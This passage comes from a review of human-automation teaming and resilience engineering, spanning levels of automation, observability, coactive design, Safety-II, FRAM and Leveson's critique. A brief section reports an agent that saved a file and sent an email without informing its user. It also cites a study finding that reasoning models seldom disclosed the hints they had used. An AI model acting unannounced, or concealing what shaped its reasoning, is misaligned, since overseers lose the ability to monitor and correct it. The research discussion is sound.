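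Researchers studying the Dutch railways made a first attempt to test the theory on a real case, the Fyra high-speed train. The trains began running between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012, more than 11 years into the project. On 17 January 2013, after many breakdowns and an incident in which ice caused a train to lose a base plate, the operators withdrew them all. They had cancelled the older service on the route when the new one began, so they had no replacement ready.

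The researchers divided the ten proto-theorems into 24 narrower statements, compared these with 176 passages from reports, videos and internal memos, and judged that 21 of the statements matched. This result gives the theory only limited support, because they chose a case they already knew to be a failure, one researcher did all the coding, and they didn't compare the theory with a rival. Some statements were also almost certain to match, such as the one that new events would challenge the system's limits, which is very likely with any new train.

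The three statements that didn't match matter more:

- that a unit has a measurable capacity for manoeuvre
- that its risk depends on how much of this capacity is left
- that capacity near saturation is different in kind from ordinary capacity

These are central to the theory, and the first two would let somebody use it to make forecasts. The researchers found the first mismatch understandable because nobody can yet measure the quantity, but they still recommended that railways adopt it as a performance indicator. Their study shows that Woods's vocabulary can be used to describe a failed project quite well. To show that the theory can be used to predict failure, they would have had to rank several new trains by their remaining capacity before any carried passengers, then see which ones had problems.

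The theory is easier to apply where capacity already has a unit of measurement. Control engineers have long tried to keep their systems away from saturation, and they can state an autopilot's remaining capacity in degrees of wheel or rudder. Woods cites a flight-control algorithm that he and two colleagues developed to return smoothly to normal control after an anomaly. A hospital has no single measure of remaining capacity, but it could record several quantities, such as free beds, nurses on call and patients who could safely leave.

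Such records would make it possible to test at least two of the proto-theorems. If the seventh is right, hospitals that cut their spare capacity should do better on ordinary days and worse on the most difficult ones than similar hospitals that kept it. If they did no worse on the difficult days, they had not needed the capacity they cut.

The tenth is easier to test. In the full theory, Woods expects units to overestimate their ordinary capacity and underestimate how demands will change. A researcher could ask ward managers in October how many extra patients they could take in one night and how fast they could open the beds. The researcher could then hold an unannounced drill in January. If most managers could take at least as many patients as they had said, Woods would be wrong about which way people err.

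## How should people and machines share the work?

A hospital or airline that brings in automation also decides how much its staff will still see, practise and control when something unexpected happens. Researchers have proposed two main ways to make that decision. One is to choose how much of each stage of a task to automate. The other is to design how people and machines will monitor and redirect one another.

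### Levels and stages of automation

Levels of automation are scales that rank designs by how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The best-known scale began with underwater robots. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying how people might operate such robots from a distance. They did not believe anyone could yet build a robot that would do the work alone, so they set out the options in between. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a simplified version:

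| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
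| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

One step on the scale can make a large difference. Suppose a program picks an ambulance for each call while the dispatcher is busy on the phone. At level 5, no ambulance leaves until the dispatcher approves it, but at level 6, even a wrongly chosen ambulance leaves unless the dispatcher vetoes it in time.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level:

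- **Acquiring information:** a hospital monitor draws attention to a patient's abnormal heartbeat.
- **Analysing it:** software combines the heartbeat with other symptoms to suggest a diagnosis.
- **Choosing an action:** it recommends a drug.
- **Carrying it out:** a pump delivers the drug.

A hospital could heavily automate the gathering and analysis of patient information, leave the choice of drug to a doctor and let a pump deliver it. For each of these stages, the designer proposes a level of automation and asks how it would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do, and lowers the level if the answers are bad.

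This method is much better than a Fitts list. Parasuraman and colleagues start from the premise that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, so they ask about the work that remains. The method also gives designers a definite choice at each stage and yields testable predictions.

### The lumberjack effect

The main prediction is that more automation will improve performance while the automation works and worsen performance when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it had a higher level, covered a later stage, or both.

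Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and by how well people did, then measured how far the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the rankings were identical, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
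| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The effect seemed much stronger in the six experiments where the extra automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that where failures are a serious concern, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same group in Berlin, because the other four did not test how well people performed manually after a failure.

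If the trade-off is real, the right degree of automation depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose a more automated dispatch program saves a minute on every call but adds 15 minutes to the delay when it fails, because the dispatcher has lost track of the vehicles. If it fails once in 500 calls, it saves about 500 minutes for every 15 it loses. If it fails once in ten, it loses more time than it saves. Even at one failure in 500, an ambulance service might reasonably refuse the program, because most callers would hardly notice the minute saved, but a patient in cardiac arrest could die during the extra 15 minutes.

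### The nuclear plant experiment

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four experiments that used other participants. Airline pilots did better with more automation, but air traffic controllers and one group of military personnel showed no effect. Another military group, which was routing drones, did worse. Only the study of controllers also tested what happened after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

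After years of running experiments in realistic simulators of industrial plants, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning gave a 2018 talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. They directly challenged the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or worsen their handling of failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation.

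Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised several objections in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the automation never failed. The crews had to deal with a valve that would not close, but the software that helped them follow procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong instructions. Another objection is that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which plant readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. An experienced operator could know which readings were important without looking at the screen.

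Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The operators' own reports suggested that more automation left them more out of touch. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports less weight because the crews' measured performance did not get worse.

These objections succeed against the claim that the lumberjack effect does not apply to complex work. But the experiment is still useful to a plant manager, because equipment can break while the software keeps working, and in that situation more automation did not noticeably harm crews. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, similarly found that railway signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even when trains were disrupted. Performance varied least between signallers at the highest level of automation,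 but mid-level automation also brought much of the benefit, possibly more cheaply.

Nobody has shown convincingly how large the lumberjack effect is among experienced people in realistic work. A good test would give licensed crews the same procedures at several degrees of automation, let them work normally for long enough to rely on the software, and then make the software skip a step.

### What a level leaves out

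Some practitioners have tried levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had based policies on a strict hierarchy of levels. The airlines revised these policies after pilots found that they could switch on the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight computer separately, in combinations that could not be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

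It can also be unclear what a level describes. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) considers a level 6 machine that does all of a task but starts only when a person asks. One could call it semi-autonomous because it is about halfway up the scale, fully autonomous because it needs no help, or not autonomous because it acts only on request. The original 1978 table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", but engineers later applied it to whole systems. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

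Levels of automation are still a good way to describe a single decision, such as whether an ambulance needs a dispatcher's approval. They are less help in deciding whether one operator should communicate with the automation privately or the whole crew should be able to follow, a question Jamieson and Skraaning faced when planning highly automated nuclear plants. Both arrangements could have the same level, but only in the second would the rest of the crew know what the operator had told the automation to do.

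### Observability, directability and joint activity

Designers who concentrate on coordination start from questions like that. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that many systems work only because people find ways to cope with uncommunicative machines. They ask designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. A machine is observable if people can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and directable if they can readily redirect it when they see a need to. The ventilator that hid a patient's decline was directable, because a nurse could change its settings at any time, but it was not very observable, so the nurse saw no reason to change them.

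In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, Woods and three colleagues included these properties in a wider account of joint activity, in which each party's actions depend on the others'. People who work together rely on a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, correct misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. Drivers on a motorway have such an agreement although they are strangers with different destinations. A driver rushing someone to hospital may break the usual rules, but switches on the hazard lights to warn the others.

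Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges in making a machine a good team member. To follow them all in one setting, suppose a hospital uses a program to schedule its operating theatres. The numbering follows the original list, but the grouping and examples are new.

| Challenge | What the scheduling program would do |
|---|---|
| **Working towards the same goal** | |
| 1. Keep to the Basic Compact | Warn staff at once if it loses access to the list of free beds |
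| 7. Negotiate goals | When a surgeon is ill, ask whether to protect urgent cases or finish on time |
| 8. Plan collaboratively | Offer a draft that staff can change in part without starting again |
| **Understanding one another** | |
| 2. Model the others' intentions and progress | Recognise that one theatre is late and its staff are already rearranging their cases |
| 3. Be predictable | Handle similar delays in similar ways |
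| 5. Reveal status and intentions | Show which operation it is about to move, and why |
| 6. Interpret signals | Recognise that a nurse who reserves an empty theatre may be expecting an emergency |
| **Adjusting to one another** | |
| 4. Be directable | Stop moving heart patients as soon as a nurse says so |
| 9. Help manage attention | Interrupt staff about a serious clash, but not about a five-minute delay |
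| 10. Keep the cost of coordination down | Avoid making staff confirm every small change |

Some of these requirements conflict. A program that learns each surgeon's habits meets the second challenge better, but staff may find it harder to predict. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* repeats Klein and colleagues' warning about this. Telling staff more about the program's plans also takes up more of their time. The list doesn't specify how much of one quality a designer should give up for another.

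The benefits of observability may also depend on the kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* that showing operators what automation was doing helped when the automation controlled individual plant components. They could not reproduce the benefit in a third experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures. This is a problem for advocates of observability because automation that carries out whole procedures is closer to the AI agents that companies are now adopting.

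### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into a method. The designer lists the steps of a task and what each requires, then asks who could do each step, how reliably, and who could help. Help may be essential, as when a robot cannot lift a box alone, or optional but useful, as when a warning helps a person who could manage without it. After choosing which kinds of help to support, the designer works out what each party must be able to observe, predict or direct for the help to work.

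They used the method in a 2013 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The analysis for picking up the hose went roughly as follows:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design therefore needed |
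|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not | Could do it easily | The operator sees the robot's video and marks the hose's position on a 3D model that the robot uses |
| Walk without falling | Had to do it alone | Could hardly help, because of the delay | A very reliable walking program |
| Position the hand | Could, but not always | Could, but not always | A virtual arm that the operator drags into place, green if the real arm can reach that position and red if it cannot |
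| Check the grip | Could not | Could, with a good view | A view from any angle, because the hand hides the hose from the robot's camera |

The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during playback. They then made the recording pause between steps and show what was coming next. This gave the operator enough observability to notice a problem, but the only remedy was to abandon the attempt. The final version added directability by letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step to correct the problem.

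In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used about 50 of these recorded sequences. Half ran without any intervention. The operator averaged nine pauses and seven corrections per run. Eight sequences still failed, but the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands with the virtual arm and had to control individual joints for the other 1%. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs, yet a designer who looked only at how often people used each control would have removed it.

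Johnson's team won with 52 points out of 60, and the runners-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but a competition can't show how much of the win came from the design method and how much from the programmers' skill. Each team's robot fell 12 times, so the walking program was not obviously the reason Johnson's team won. Johnson and colleagues also accept that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method.

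The larger limitation is the effort required of the operator, the tenth challenge, which they say they do not address directly. Each run lasted at most 30 minutes, so 16 pauses and corrections mean at least one about every two minutes. An operator with ten such robots would have to act about every 11 seconds. The design is good for a single robot in a damaged building, but a company that wants one person to supervise a fleet would need robots that require much less help.

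### Tools that criticise a person's answer

Designers can also change whether the person or the machine answers first. A critiquing tool, which has no obvious place on the ten-level scale, lets the person work out an answer and then flags any problems it finds. Early advice can distort people's own judgement, so a tool that responds only after they have formed one should do less harm when it is mistaken.

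Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested such a tool in a trial published in 1999. Before a transfusion, a technologist checks which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because a missed antibody could cause the body to attack the donated blood. The technologist tests the blood against a panel of cells and rules out antibodies one by one. The software let technologists record these steps on screen and interrupted them when a step broke its rules, for example when they ruled out an antibody but the test result did not justify it.

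Thirty-two technologists took part, half with the critiques switched on and half with them off. With the critiques, nobody gave a wrong answer on the three test cases that the software's knowledge covered. The group with critiques also did better on the fourth case, which was beyond the software's knowledge, though that difference is uncertain because it comes from a single case with about 16 people in each group. But the software did not worsen its users' performance on that case, whereas the flight-planning tool worsened some pilots' performance when it reached its limits.

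Some of the improvement may have come from learning, because each critique also reminded the technologist of a rule. The method also worked because technologists already ruled out antibodies in separate, visible steps. A doctor who makes a diagnosis in their head would give the software only a conclusion to criticise, and by then it might be too late to find the mistake behind it. Software that critiques saves little labour, since the person still does the whole task. It makes most sense where mistakes are serious and people have time to do the work.

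### Sharing control or handing it over

A driver and a car can divide control in two ways. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) follow Sheridan and Verplank in calling control traded when person and machine do a task at different times, and shared when they do it together. Control is traded when a car steers itself until it signals the driver to take over. In one kind of shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the computer has selected, and the driver feels this and can go along with it or resist.

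The case for sharing control is that it avoids sudden handovers. With a shared wheel, the driver is already steering when the computer misses a motorcycle. The wheel also provides both observability and directability, because the driver can feel which way the computer is steering and overrule it by turning the wheel.

The case for trading control is that shared control leaves the driver with all the work of driving and, by one earlier assessment, improves only slightly on manual driving. Traded control also lets a computer take over briefly when a person would be too slow. Automatic emergency braking does this, and a gentle push on the pedal would be a poor substitute. Watching the automation does not always make drivers less aware. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness because they had a reason to keep watching the road. *Effect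 of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes earlier findings on workload and attention as mixed.

After debating the question in front of students for ten years, de Winter and colleagues agreed that trading control works better in simple surroundings and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones. So a car might steer itself on an empty motorway but share the wheel on a busy suburban road. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation, but found only a few experiments that compared sharing with trading directly.

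When control passes from one party to another, someone has to decide who may start the transfer. In *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, Palanque separates the right to start a transfer from the authority to act and from responsibility for the result. A machine can release control without determining who takes over.

### Language-model agents and the ten challenges

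Klein and colleagues thought that future agents might join a team much as a young child or a novice does, understanding language literally and with little feel for nuance. Agents built on large language models already exceed part of that prediction. About a decade ago, the National Academies noted that Siri interpreted each utterance in isolation. Current agents use the whole conversation to interpret a request, a clear advance on the sixth challenge. A user can also redirect an agent with a sentence, argue with it about priorities or ask it to rewrite half of a plan. These agents are far ahead of any cockpit computer in directability, goal negotiation and collaborative planning.

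They are weaker at volunteering what they are about to do. In the 2026 study by Pochampally and colleagues, the agent saved a file without saying so and sent an email without showing it first. It could presumably have described either step if a student had asked, but the fifth challenge requires a machine to make its intentions obvious to people who don't know what to ask.

Letting people read an agent's written reasoning may not be enough. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases where a model had used one. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The figures are out of date because newer models have replaced both, but the method is still a good test of whether people can learn what they need to know from a display of reasoning.

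Agents also have trouble building a shared understanding over several messages, which is relevant to the second challenge. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models the same instructions either all at once or a piece at a time. The models performed 39% worse, on average, when the instructions came in pieces. They tended to guess the missing details too early and then rely on their guesses. Those models are old now too, but people often work out what they want by discussing it, so the result should worry anyone who expects an agent to behave like a colleague.

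Predictability is difficult because an agent can take different steps on different days in response to the same request. The first challenge is difficult because an agent can't warn people about failures it doesn't detect. For example, nobody noticed the fault in the login checks that Lovable's agent wrote.

The easiest remedy is to make the agent ask permission before every step, which is level 5 on the old scale. This meets the fifth challenge but fails the ninth and tenth. Approving 60 steps at ten seconds each takes ten minutes, and most users will soon approve without reading. The students' complaints suggest it would be better for the agent to ask first only when a step is hard to undo. Nobody can recall an email once the professor has read it, but the students could easily delete the file, so a short note afterwards would have been enough for the file.

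## Can resilience be measured and managed?

Even if a hospital decides sensibly which steps an AI program may take without permission, it may not know how its staff would cope if the program failed. The hospital's accident record is a poor guide, because a ward that has gone a year without a serious incident may be well prepared or just lucky.

Hollnagel calls the thinking behind such records Safety-I, the view that a system is safe "if as little as possible goes wrong" (Hollnagel, 2017, in *Health Care*). Managers who hold this view look for failures and remove their causes. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under both expected and unexpected conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Managers who adopt it spend more time studying ordinary work because, in his view, the same everyday adjustments explain both successes and accidents.

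Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, gives an example from air traffic control. The standard wording for clearing one arriving flight takes 4.7 seconds to say. Controllers cut it to 3.0 seconds by dropping words such as "identified", "cleared" and "approved". Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need about 700. If every transmission were as long as this clearance, the standard wording would take 55 minutes of each hour and the short version 35, not counting the time pilots take to read instructions back.

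Controllers who shorten the standard wording to keep traffic moving could leave a pilot unsure whether they had cleared the flight. After such an incident, a Safety-I manager would probably insist on the standard wording, while a Safety-II manager would first want to know how controllers could use it and still handle the hour's traffic.

### The four potentials and the Resilience Analysis Grid

Hollnagel doubts that anyone can measure resilience directly. He suggests rating the four potentials that make it possible: the potentials to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. His Resilience Analysis Grid (which many researchers call the Resilience Assessment Grid) provides example questions about each, which users adapt to their own workplace. The table gives invented questions for a ward where an AI program alerts nurses to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

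| Potential | Sample questions for the ward |
|---|---|
| Respond | Which failures of the alert program do we have a plan for? How quickly could we put the plan into action at night? |
| Monitor | What would show us that the alerts were getting worse before a patient came to harm? Who checks, and how often? |
| Learn | Do we review alerts that helped as well as alerts that failed? What have we changed as a result? |
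| Anticipate | Who considers how a software update or a new kind of patient might affect the alerts? How far ahead do they look? |

Writing good questions takes some work. In *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department*, Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022) developed questions for a Danish hospital department through interviews, two rounds of expert review and a pilot.

*The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) reviews 12 health-care studies that used the grid. In one of them, 77 nurses in a British acute medical unit rated 37 items from "poor" to "excellent". The researcher averaged the ratings for each potential and plotted them on a chart. A ward that scored 4.2 out of 5 for responding and 1.9 for anticipating would have some idea of where to start improving. But 23 of the 37 items concerned responding and only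 three concerned anticipating, so one badly worded item could shift the score for anticipating considerably.

Hollnagel meant organisations to repeat the exercise and follow their own profile over time. He does not consider the grid suitable for comparing organisations. Only one of the 12 studies repeated the exercise. All 12 reported that it helped show how frontline staff manage everyday work, but Safi and colleagues could not tell how anyone had acted on the suggestions or how these had improved care.

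A high score may also reflect confidence more than capacity. If Woods is right that people normally misjudge how much capacity they have left, their questionnaire answers will reflect that error. *Quantifying resilience potentials in construction*, a pilot study from the building industry, acknowledges that the grid measures only potential resilience. A hospital could compare ward ratings with actual performance by switching off the alert program in a drill and timing how long each ward takes to notice. If wards that rate themselves highly for monitoring are no quicker than the rest, the rating is of little use.

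### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

Hollnagel's other main tool, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is a way to study how ordinary adjustments combine. The analyst lists the functions, or activities, that make up the work and describes each by six aspects. For a nurse on the invented ward who checks a patient after an alert, they might be:

| Aspect | What it means | Checking a patient after an alert |
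|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The alert on the nurse's phone |
| Output | What it produces | A decision on whether to call a doctor |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | The patient's measurements are in the record |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The nurse's time and a blood-pressure monitor |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The ward's sepsis procedure |
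| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | The nurse must respond within 15 minutes |

The analyst then considers how each function's output might vary, for example by coming late or being imprecise, and traces the effects on the functions that depend on it. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to dampen variation that could do harm and encourage variation that helps.

On this ward, nurses are supposed to enter each patient's measurements at the bedside. On a busy night, it is quicker to write them on paper and type them all in at the end of the round. Because a nurse does this one night, three alerts arrive together at 2:40 instead of one at a time. Each check takes eight minutes, so the nurse can't start the third until 2:56, a minute after the deadline. To avoid missing it, the nurse marks the third alert as answered at 2:54, intending to see that patient next.

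Marking an alert as answered also silences the program for that patient for two hours, to spare nurses repeated alarms. Another patient then falls out of bed, and the nurse runs to help. At 3:15 a blood result arrives that would have set off a second alert for the third patient, but the nurse's phone stays quiet.

Entering measurements in batches, setting a deadline and silencing repeated alarms are all reasonable. When ordinary variations like these coincide and reinforce one another, Hollnagel calls it "resonance", a term borrowed from physics. The ward could reduce the variation by giving nurses tablets to use at the bedside. It could also ask the supplier to let any new result override the silence.

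FRAM depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. One function's output can feed any of the other five aspects of another function, so a model with 20 functions has 1,900 possible connections, and the analyst has to decide which are worth following. The method also doesn't estimate how often three alerts will arrive together, though the ward could find that in the program's log.

### Leveson's objections and her alternative

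Leveson, who edited the founding book of resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, has become a severe critic of Safety-II. She considers Hollnagel's account of Safety-I a straw man. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that in 40 years as a safety engineer she had not come across an industry that worked that way. Engineers analyse hazards and design against them before anything goes wrong, and they talk about "unknown unknowns" because they know they can't foresee everything.

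Leveson (2026) also objects to defining safety by what goes right. In *Safety-III*, she points out that a chemical plant could meet its production quota more often while releasing more toxic waste. People can draw the wrong lesson from success too. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a patient to receive a massive overdose.

Leveson's own approach begins with losses, such as a patient's death, and works back to hazards, the system states that could lead to them. She explains accidents as failures to control hazards. The controller may be a nurse, a program, a manager or a regulator, and needs feedback about whatever it controls. In her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst takes each action available to a controller and asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it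 at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

The best remedy is a design that makes the hazard impossible. If a hospital's feeding tubes don't fit its drips, nobody can connect them by mistake. Training and warnings are weaker because they only make the mistake less likely.

The charge that Hollnagel's Safety-I caricatures existing safety practice is more accurate for aviation than for hospitals. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, describe incident reporting as a cornerstone of traditional patient safety, which is close to Hollnagel's picture of Safety-I. Leveson replies that hospitals have always tried to prevent infections and other harm in advance, but concedes they use few formal methods to do so. Hollnagel recommends keeping Safety-I alongside Safety-II, though Leveson complains that he does so after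 attacking it for 200 pages.

She finds it hard to understand his claim that things go right and wrong in the same way. If a driver brakes too late, she argues, asking what did not go right is the same as asking what went wrong. But one of her own cases helps explain the claim. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient came to harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had never mattered. This operation, which was new to the hospital, required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The doctor and nurse did not discuss the drug when handing over the patient, and the electronic record did not show who was responsible for giving it.

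The nurse did what had always worked before. Investigators had to know this to explain the accident, though Leveson says she can't imagine why they would spend time on how things usually go right. They also had to find out what was different this time, as she insists. Investigators applied her method to this problem after it had occurred three times, so a hospital that used the method only after accidents would still be too slow.

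*Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, on the Danish patient-safety site patientsikkerhed.dk, responded that Leveson was drawing on models and methods from the Second World War. Leveson herself says that the approach is not new. The blog post *Safe by design?* (2020) identifies a deeper difference, which is that Leveson thinks a system that depends on people's adaptations is dangerous because its designers have not done their job, while resilience engineers think such dependence is inevitable.

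These positions are partly compatible. A hospital can reduce how often its nurses have to improvise without ever eliminating the need. Pedersen, in *Standardisation or resilience*, criticises Safety-II writers for separating stability from change, and everyday work gives this criticism some support. For example, a resuscitation team can improvise quickly partly because every emergency trolley has the same layout. Provan, Woods, Dekker and Rae (2019), in *Safety II professionals*, also leave room for direction from above. They contrast centralised control with "guided adaptability", so on their view somebody still has to do the guiding.

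### Does any of this reduce harm?

Cooper (2020) argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* that nobody has shown Safety-II to work. Cooper cites Patriarca and colleagues, whose review of 472 publications on resilience engineering did not report any that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Pillay reviewed 46 works on resilience engineering in safety management and found no quantitative studies of its usefulness.

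Later evidence from health care is only a little better. Birkeli and colleagues screened 5,298 records and found 22 articles describing 16 tools for learning from work that goes well. Five of the articles were not empirical, and few of the studies examined what happened to patients. Most tested whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or improved staff wellbeing.

The tool with the most articles was Learning from Excellence, in which staff report colleagues' good work and a team looks for lessons in it. In one children's intensive care unit, 93% of the staff who answered a survey agreed that it could improve morale, and 87% that it could improve care. Another unit used it to praise good prescribing and reported that its use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%. That is a good result if patients' infections were treated equally well, but the fall alone doesn't show that they were.

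The result closest to a reduction in harm came from a British acute medical unit. Its staff chose a "save of the month", worked out why the patient's care had gone well and tried to make those conditions more common. The unit reported that its cardiac arrest rate fell by more than half. Birkeli and colleagues give the two rates in different units, which makes the size of the drop uncertain. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, especially if the unit started the project because of an unusually bad spell.

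Such results are weak, but they date from 2017 and 2019, so Cooper went too far in saying that no peer-reviewed empirical evidence existed. The 16 tools also count against the claim that Safety-II has no practical methods of its own beyond FRAM, though they do not answer the main complaint.

The shortage of evidence on harm has a practical cause as well. Suppose four patients in every 1,000 have a cardiac arrest and a new tool prevents a quarter of them. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single ward can't provide that many, but researchers there could measure something more frequent, such as the time from the first sign of sepsis to treatment, if they already know that it affects survival.

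Cooper compares Safety-II with decades of research on traditional methods, including behaviour-based safety, which Cooper has worked on since the 1990s. In health care, this comparison makes traditional methods look better than the evidence supports. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, note that despite major investment in patient safety, relatively few evaluations have shown convincing reductions in harm. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain’t What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, defends Safety-I by arguing that strategies carried out in its name do not always follow its original systems thinking. That may be true, but advocates of Safety-II could excuse their own failures in the same way.

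Some of Cooper's other evidence is less persuasive. Cooper describes deep-sea skippers who keep fishing in worsening conditions as "pure RE philosophy in action", and contrasts them with fleets where formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal incidents. The halving is a good argument for rules, but the skippers are a poor example of resilience engineering, because Woods warned NASA about this kind of pressure to carry on. Cooper also cites a FRAM study in health care in which 39 of 40 sources of variation involved staff behaviour, and suggests that behaviour-based methods could therefore help. Typing in measurements late on the invented ward is also staff behaviour, but a tablet or a software change would deal with it better than coaching the nurses.

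Cooper is more convincing on measurement. Australian construction companies have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to record what they do to manage safety. Researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and accidents, and scores on Hollnagel's grid could be just as uninformative. Accident counts can also be unreliable. Leveson cites organisations that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. People hid minor incidents, nobody learned from them, and serious accidents increased.

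### What the two approaches advise for an AI program

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply systems safety to AI, largely in Leveson's form. AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates one group from another, such as patients with and without sepsis. Kroll and colleagues argue that a good score shows only that a component works, and they say the same of alignment training and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They consider this work necessary but not sufficient, because an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

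One example is an American program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of past care to estimate how ill people were. Black patients had spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it.

An analyst using Leveson's method on the sepsis program would start with a hazard, such as a patient with sepsis going untreated. The analyst would then examine actions that could lead to it, including silencing the alerts, and ask whether they could stay silent too long. This would probably reveal the problem with the two-hour limit before the hospital switched the program on, and the supplier could correct it in the software.

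An analyst following Hollnagel would begin by spending some nights on the ward, and would learn there that nurses type in their measurements together, which no design document would mention. Hollnagel also expects people to pay less attention once a machine takes over monitoring, so the ward should check whether nurses still notice sick patients who have not set off an alert. Joint activity testing would help show how much worse nurses do when the program is wrong.

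Kroll and colleagues describe humans as "often the most hazardous components" of a system. This is close to the attitude that Hollnagel attributes to Safety-I and that Leveson says engineers don't hold. But Kroll and colleagues also think investigators should generally assume that people acted in good faith on the information they had. And they criticise developers for shifting the work of controlling risk to operators and users, as a hospital would if it responded to poor alerts by telling nurses to be more vigilant.

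The two camps agree on much of this. Both look beyond individual blame and study the people, software and management together. Leveson accepts that people must be able to handle unexpected events, and says they can do so only if the system gives them accurate information in time, which is very close to what Woods means by observability. Both would keep checking the program after installation, because patients, staff and software all change. Kroll and colleagues also recommend honest reviews of near misses and senior staff dedicated to safety, much as Woods did for NASA.

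Leveson and Woods would still divide a limited budget differently. Leveson would first spend on redesigning the alerts so that a patient's safety did not depend on a nurse remembering to go back. Woods would also want to keep some spare capacity, such as an extra nurse at night, for problems the redesign had missed. Few studies have measured harm, so a hospital that could afford only one of these would have to choose largely on the basis of its own records and trials.

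## When is it safer to take people out of the work?

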